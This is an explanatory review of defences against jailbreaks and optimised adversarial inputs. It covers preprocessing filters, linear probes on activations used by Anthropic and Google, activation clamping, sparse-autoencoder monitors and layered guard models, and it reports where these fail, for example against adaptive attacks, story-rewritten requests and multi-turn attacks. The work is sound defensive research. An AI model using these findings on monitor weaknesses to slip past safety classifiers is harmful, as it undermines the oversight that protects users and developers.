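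Lossy compression, as in JPEG files, describes small blocks of an image as mixtures of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the amount of each. If it rounds the amount of a fine pattern to the nearest multiple of 10, a perturbation that adds 4 units to a block with none of that pattern disappears, while one that adds 6 is rounded up to 10. Both methods take very little computation, but they also remove real detail, which matters most when a model has to read small text in a screenshot.

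Denoising uses a generative model, which has learned what natural images look like, to reconstruct the picture without the perturbation. Some versions first add random noise to mask the optimised pattern. One such version more than halved the success of universal perturbations in the tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Denoising can preserve more detail than a heavy blur, but it needs much more computation and may add false details.

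An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can include it in the search and look for noise that survives it. Jain and colleagues, reviewing work on images up to 2023, report that attackers with full access can overcome preprocessing defences in this way. They mention one denoising method that nobody had yet broken, but later analyses suggested it had survived mainly because attacking it took so much computation. Attackers had also evaded detectors of adversarial images, even when they couldn't see the detectors' weights.

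### Testing a filter

A filter that blocks known suffixes may still fail against an attacker who knows about the filter. In 2025, researchers found that adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published defences, although most of the twelve had originally reported almost no successful attacks. In the Gemini tests, one defence inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email, which disrupts how the model splits hidden instructions into tokens. One automated attack succeeded only 18% of the time against this defence, but its success rate rose to 82% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defended model.

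A sound test therefore has to optimise attacks against the complete system, including any cleaning, deletion or voting, with enough computation for the search. It also has to include attacks that read fluently. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG on SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. But they optimised it on a simplified stand-in for the defence, so the result may reflect a weak attack.

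The tester should also count the best result from any attack, adaptive or not. Against the perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0, for example, two of the three attacks did worse after the researchers adapted them. A real attacker would have kept the earlier versions, which succeeded at least 98% of the time.

The harmless prompts should be chosen as carefully as the attacks and should resemble the system's real traffic. False-alarm rates should be reported separately for code, short messages and different languages, because a low average can hide a high rate for one group. The test also needs enough harmless prompts. If a filter raises no false alarms on 1,000 of them, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than ten per million would take about 300,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm.

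## Monitoring internal activations

A text filter uses only the tokens, but a monitor of internal activations can also use what the model has computed from them. It can detect that an input is abnormal, because its activations differ from those for ordinary prompts, or that a dangerous concept, such as how to make a weapon, is active. A monitor that detects only abnormal inputs can flag optimised gibberish that harmlessly gets the model to write a poem, and miss a plainly worded question about making nerve gas.

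*GUARD-SLM* (2026) describes evidence that activations for benign and harmful requests often overlap, while activations for jailbreaks move outside the normal range, especially in the lower and middle layers. A detector of abnormal activations might therefore catch a disguised harmful request but miss the same request in plain words, though the model's training should lead it to refuse the plain version.

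### How a linear probe works

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation vector $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a toy model has two activations, and training a probe on harmful and harmless requests gives $w$ = (1, 2) and $b$ = −6. A harmless question with activations (1, 1) scores 1 + 2 − 6 = −3, which gives about a 5% probability that it is harmful. A harmful request with activations (4, 3) scores 4 + 6 − 6 = 4, which gives about 98%.

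Suppose a strange input produces (21, −9). Its score is 21 − 18 − 6 = −3, the same as the harmless question's, although the two points are more than 22 units apart. The score doesn't change when an activation moves parallel to the line that divides harmful from harmless, only when it moves towards or away from that line. To detect the strange input, the developer would have to measure its distance from typical activations or train another probe on examples of optimised inputs.

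*NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a harmfulness probe at each layer of a language model, using 3,600 examples that included attacks. The probes' accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones. Barez and colleagues caution against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network, since the model may not use it. This matters less for a monitor than for an explanation, because a monitor needs only a reliable correlation. But a correlation that holds on the training examples may fail on other inputs.

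### What distinguishes optimised prompts

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, tested whether optimised prompts can be detected from a model's activations. They used the evil-twins method to make gibberish equivalents of ordinary prompts for 17 open models with up to three billion parameters, and for a small model they had trained on children's stories. After discarding poor matches, they had 532 to 1,156 optimised prompts for each open model.

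Melamed and colleagues had the training text for two of the models, Pythia-1.4B and the story model. For both, the optimised prompts used rarer tokens than the natural prompts did, and their token use was more even. On a scale where 1 means every token appears equally often, the optimised prompts scored 0.93 for Pythia and 0.90 for the story model, compared with 0.80 and 0.71 for natural prompts. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned little about rare tokens, which could give those tokens a stronger signal during the search.

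To look for a signature in the activations, they took the activation vector at each prompt's last token and compared the averages for the two kinds of prompt, one dimension at a time:

$$\Delta_j = \bar h_{\text{natural},\,j} - \bar h_{\text{optimised},\,j}$$

At every layer, the researchers trained probes on the dimensions where the average activations for natural and optimised prompts differed most. For example, if the averages in a two-dimensional model were (3, 1) for natural prompts and (3.2, 5) for optimised ones, the differences would be −0.2 and −4, and a probe limited to one dimension would use the second.

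These probes separated the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, even with only a few dimensions. The paper plots the accuracies but gives no percentages in the text. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe to separate two sets of natural prompts, it did little better than chance, as expected.

It also did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from random ones. This is surprising, because random tokens ought to produce unusual activations too. Taken at face value, the result means the probes detect traces of the search and would miss other gibberish. Some of those traces may come from the last token, since the optimised prompts in the paper's Pythia examples end in odd clusters of punctuation. Comparing prompts with the same last token would test this.

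Melamed and colleagues tested whether optimised prompts work through a separate mechanism in the dimensions that distinguish them from natural prompts. If they did, setting those dimensions to zero should disable the optimised prompts and leave the natural ones mostly intact. The test measured how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Zeroing the distinctive dimensions changed more of these tokens than zeroing random ones, but in most layers it affected both kinds of prompt about equally. This suggests that the model uses the same dimensions for both kinds of prompt, with different values, rather than a separate mechanism for optimised ones. A developer could therefore use these dimensions to detect optimised prompts, but couldn't remove the dimensions without harming ordinary use.

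Melamed and colleagues propose putting a probe like this at an intermediate layer to alert a model's provider. Their results on chat models offer some support for placing it there. Predictions for the paired prompts started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. But they don't report a false-alarm rate on real traffic, and all their optimised prompts came from GCG. The probes might not recognise fluent attacks, which lack the rare tokens. They also wouldn't distinguish a dangerous prompt from a harmless one, since the natural prompts behind the gibberish were ordinary instructions and passages of text.

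### A probe in front of Claude

Companies have mainly deployed probes to detect dangerous content. Anthropic's earlier defence, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check prompts and replies. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a lower-compute system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe uses Claude's activations to score every exchange while Claude writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system gives the two scores almost equal weight.

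A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the probe raises no alarm. They also gave more weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Otherwise, training would penalise the probe for treating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

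A probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

They tested four designs by paying people to look for jailbreaks. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The table shows how much computation each design uses, as a percentage of what the earlier design uses.

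| Design | Cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest benefit is that the design uses about an eighth as much compute as the next most efficient one. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, but two designs without a probe in this table refused less traffic. The evidence that it is more robust is also weak, because testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the two-classifier design's rate they would have been expected to find fewer than two. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found an attack that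 got the model to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

The probe would be impractical as a filter on its own. It sent about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the classifier, while the complete system refused about 500. In a separate test, with both set to the same false-alarm rate on general conversations, the probe caught almost as many recorded jailbreaks as the Haiku classifier but flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

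These attacks came from people, and the paper reports no separate result for optimised gibberish. The probe might catch a gibberish suffix on a weapons question because the reply would contain dangerous content. It would probably not react to noise that made Claude state a false fact about the Eiffel Tower, because that reply would contain nothing dangerous.

### Inputs unlike the training data

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on other kinds of input, especially very long prompts. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

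A basic linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short attack. If ten consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 9,990 score −1, the average over the prompt is −0.99, even though the average over those ten tokens is 5. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected therefore computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest. The table compares it with the basic probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked to classify each prompt. The first three rows give the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, and the rest give the percentage of attacks missed.

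| Test | Basic probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless, very long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
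| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The new design almost eliminated the problem with long prompts, although its training data included none. Using the highest score can cause more false alarms, for the same reason that windowed perplexity filters do. Another design that used the highest score flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The known jailbreaks are the closest test here to optimised noise, because they include suffixes of the kind that GCG produces. The selected probe missed only 2.4% of them, but they all use public methods, and the paper doesn't report the suffixes separately. The stories that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to disguise each request were much harder to catch. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Any monitor can fail against inputs optimised to evade it, so its miss rate on existing attacks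 is a minimum.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model. But it would still wrongly flag about 7,000 of every million ordinary coding prompts, so the researchers also tested it as a first stage that decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

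### Keeping activations within a normal range

A developer can also change activations that leave the normal range, instead of raising an alarm. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) described an early version, which penalised activations outside an estimated safe region and used an automatic search to choose which layers to penalise and how strongly.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) limits activations along a single direction. The direction distinguishes a model acting as its usual assistant from the same model playing other characters. If $v$ is the direction and $\tau$ the lowest permitted reading, each activation $h$ becomes

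$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $v$ scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ = 5, a reading of 3 rises to 5, while a reading of 8 stays the same. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 responses, in which the model acted either as itself or as another character. They applied this minimum to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

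Without the limit, the tested models gave harmful replies 65–89% of the time when instructed to play a harmful character. The limit reduced the number of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks of general ability. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well the limit works. The jailbreaks were also readable, whereas optimised noise might not move the activations along this direction at all.

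Normal activation readings differ between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits set on English don't transfer to other languages. If a language's normal readings fall below the English limit, the method will alter ordinary replies in that language even without an attack.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can impose a broader limit if its reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer, because this discards whatever the SAE's dictionary can't express. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this reduced the median success rate of GCG across six models from 55% to 19%. According to the main text, the attackers optimised their suffixes against the protected models, but a figure caption describes the same numbers as a test of transferred suffixes, which would be easier to defend against.

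The SAE's protection and side effects depend on the layer where it is added. On Gemma 2 9B, suffixes made for the unprotected model worked 77% of the time without the SAE, 1% with it at layer 5, 14% at layer 20 and 51% at layer 35. But adding it at layer 5 also damaged the model's ability to refuse, and the model complied with 12% of harmful requests that had no suffix. The SAE helped less against ready-made jailbreak prompts, whose average success rate fell from 23% to 16% as scored by one automatic judge and from 45% to 41% as scored by another.

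A detector can reduce such side effects by limiting when the intervention applies. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki et al., 2026) tested this on models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images. An attacker disrupted the robot by showing an optimised patch in some of the images. A linear probe caught 82–85% of the images with a patch and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others. When the probe detected a patch, the system suppressed an SAE feature that tended to be active when a patch was present. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which one of the models, π0.5, completed its task.

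| Condition | No intervention | Suppression after detection | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 |
| Patch shown three times | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 |
| Patch shown ten times | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 |

Constant suppression gave worse results than no intervention in every condition, so the detector was essential. The complete defence helped only modestly. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so chance could easily explain a difference of two or three points. On a second model, SmolVLA, the defence improved performance by less than two points under attack and reduced it by almost five points when there was no attack. Horiba and colleagues leave tests on unfamiliar attacks to future work.

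*Tripwire* (2026) applies a similar idea to chat models, changing a set of safety-related neurons only when a detector responds. With 1,000 neurons, average attack success was between 1.3% and 6.5% on four models. The defence lowered answer quality by at most 3.6% and made replies take up to 15% longer, and the defended models refused at most 2.5% of harmless requests. Most of the defences in that comparison worked well against GCG, but a language model that writes varied, readable jailbreaks got past many of them.

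Constant intervention doesn't always do so much harm. When Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed attention hijacking, it barely affected ordinary tasks, perhaps because the suppression changes so little of the computation.

### SAE readings compared with raw activations

A developer can build a monitor on SAE features instead of raw activations. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a typical method, which uses 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts. The method rescales the features to comparable sizes, then trains a linear probe with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The threshold is chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts, which in real use would be up to 50,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

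The main argument for this approach is that people can inspect the result. A probe on raw activations has thousands of weights with no obvious meaning, but a sparse probe on SAE features uses only a few features, each of which may have a description. Someone could then notice that a monitor for weapons was responding to chemistry homework. Developers can also suppress a specific feature, as in the robot experiment.

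SAE features may also help to recognise optimised text, because different optimised suffixes activate some of the same features. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average overlap of 0.36 between the sets of features activated by two suffixes, and 0.09 between those activated by a suffix and by random text, where 1 would mean identical sets. Even if the shared features respond only to odd punctuation, a monitor could use them until attackers switched to fluent suffixes.

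In practice, the descriptions can be unhelpful. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) lists features that are strongly active on harmful requests, but their descriptions include musicians' accomplishments, healthy drinks and a web programming framework. Either the descriptions are wrong or the features respond to something incidental, so they would not help a person understand an alarm. Most of the listed features were also inactive on jailbreaks, so a monitor that relied on them would fail on jailbreaks, where it is most needed.

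Raw activations keep all the information, whereas an SAE's reconstruction leaves part of the activations unexplained, and that part might contain the signal. SAE readings are also easier to disturb. Li and colleagues found that changing one token could transform them while hardly affecting probes on the raw activations. Each SAE feature also needs about as much computation as a whole linear probe at the same layer, so computing all 131,072 features in a typical dictionary takes about 131,072 times as much computation as running one probe. A monitor that needs only a few features can avoid most of this computation with some types of SAE, but not with those that compare all the features to find the strongest.

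Both approaches can rely on shortcuts in the training data. If every harmful example came from one collection with a distinctive format, a probe could learn to detect the format instead of the harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors of malicious prompts on unfamiliar kinds of data and reports that SAE features also have this problem.

On this evidence, raw activations are better for detection, and both the Anthropic and Google systems use them. SAEs are more useful for investigating what a probe has learned or choosing what to suppress. A direct comparison on optimised inputs, with equal false-alarm rates on real traffic, would be stronger evidence than these separate studies.

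### Combinations of filters, probes and output checks

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured combinations of text-based defences, including a perplexity filter and several guard models, which are safety classifiers such as Llama Guard. The table shows the average reduction in attack success on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the change in answer quality on three others, both in per cent. PromptGuard (86 million parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion) are guard models.

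| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 19.2 | −8.9 |
| PromptGuard on prompts | 54.0 | −0.8 |
| Perplexity filter and PromptGuard | 69.6 | −9.1 |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard on prompts | 86.7 | −9.6 |
| The same two with a perplexity filter | 90.2 | −12.1 |
| Two guards on prompts, two on replies | 94.6 | −7.8 |

The perplexity filter helped PromptGuard considerably but added little when WildGuard was already in use, and none of the three combinations that Luo and Han recommend includes the filter. The last combination in the table also worked on newer models, reducing attack success by 92% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. However, it rejected 7–8% of a set of harmless but borderline prompts, while the unprotected models rejected none.

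Luo and Han didn't include an activation probe. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a classifier that evaluates both the prompt and the reply, but didn't include a perplexity filter. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model that checks only prompts. None of these studies measured a perplexity filter, a probe and an output check together.

A third defence would help more if it missed different attacks from the other two. Two defences that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a classifier agreed less than scores from two classifiers did, and that pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. Comparing a probe with a perplexity filter in the same way would show whether the filter catches any gibberish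 that the probe misses.
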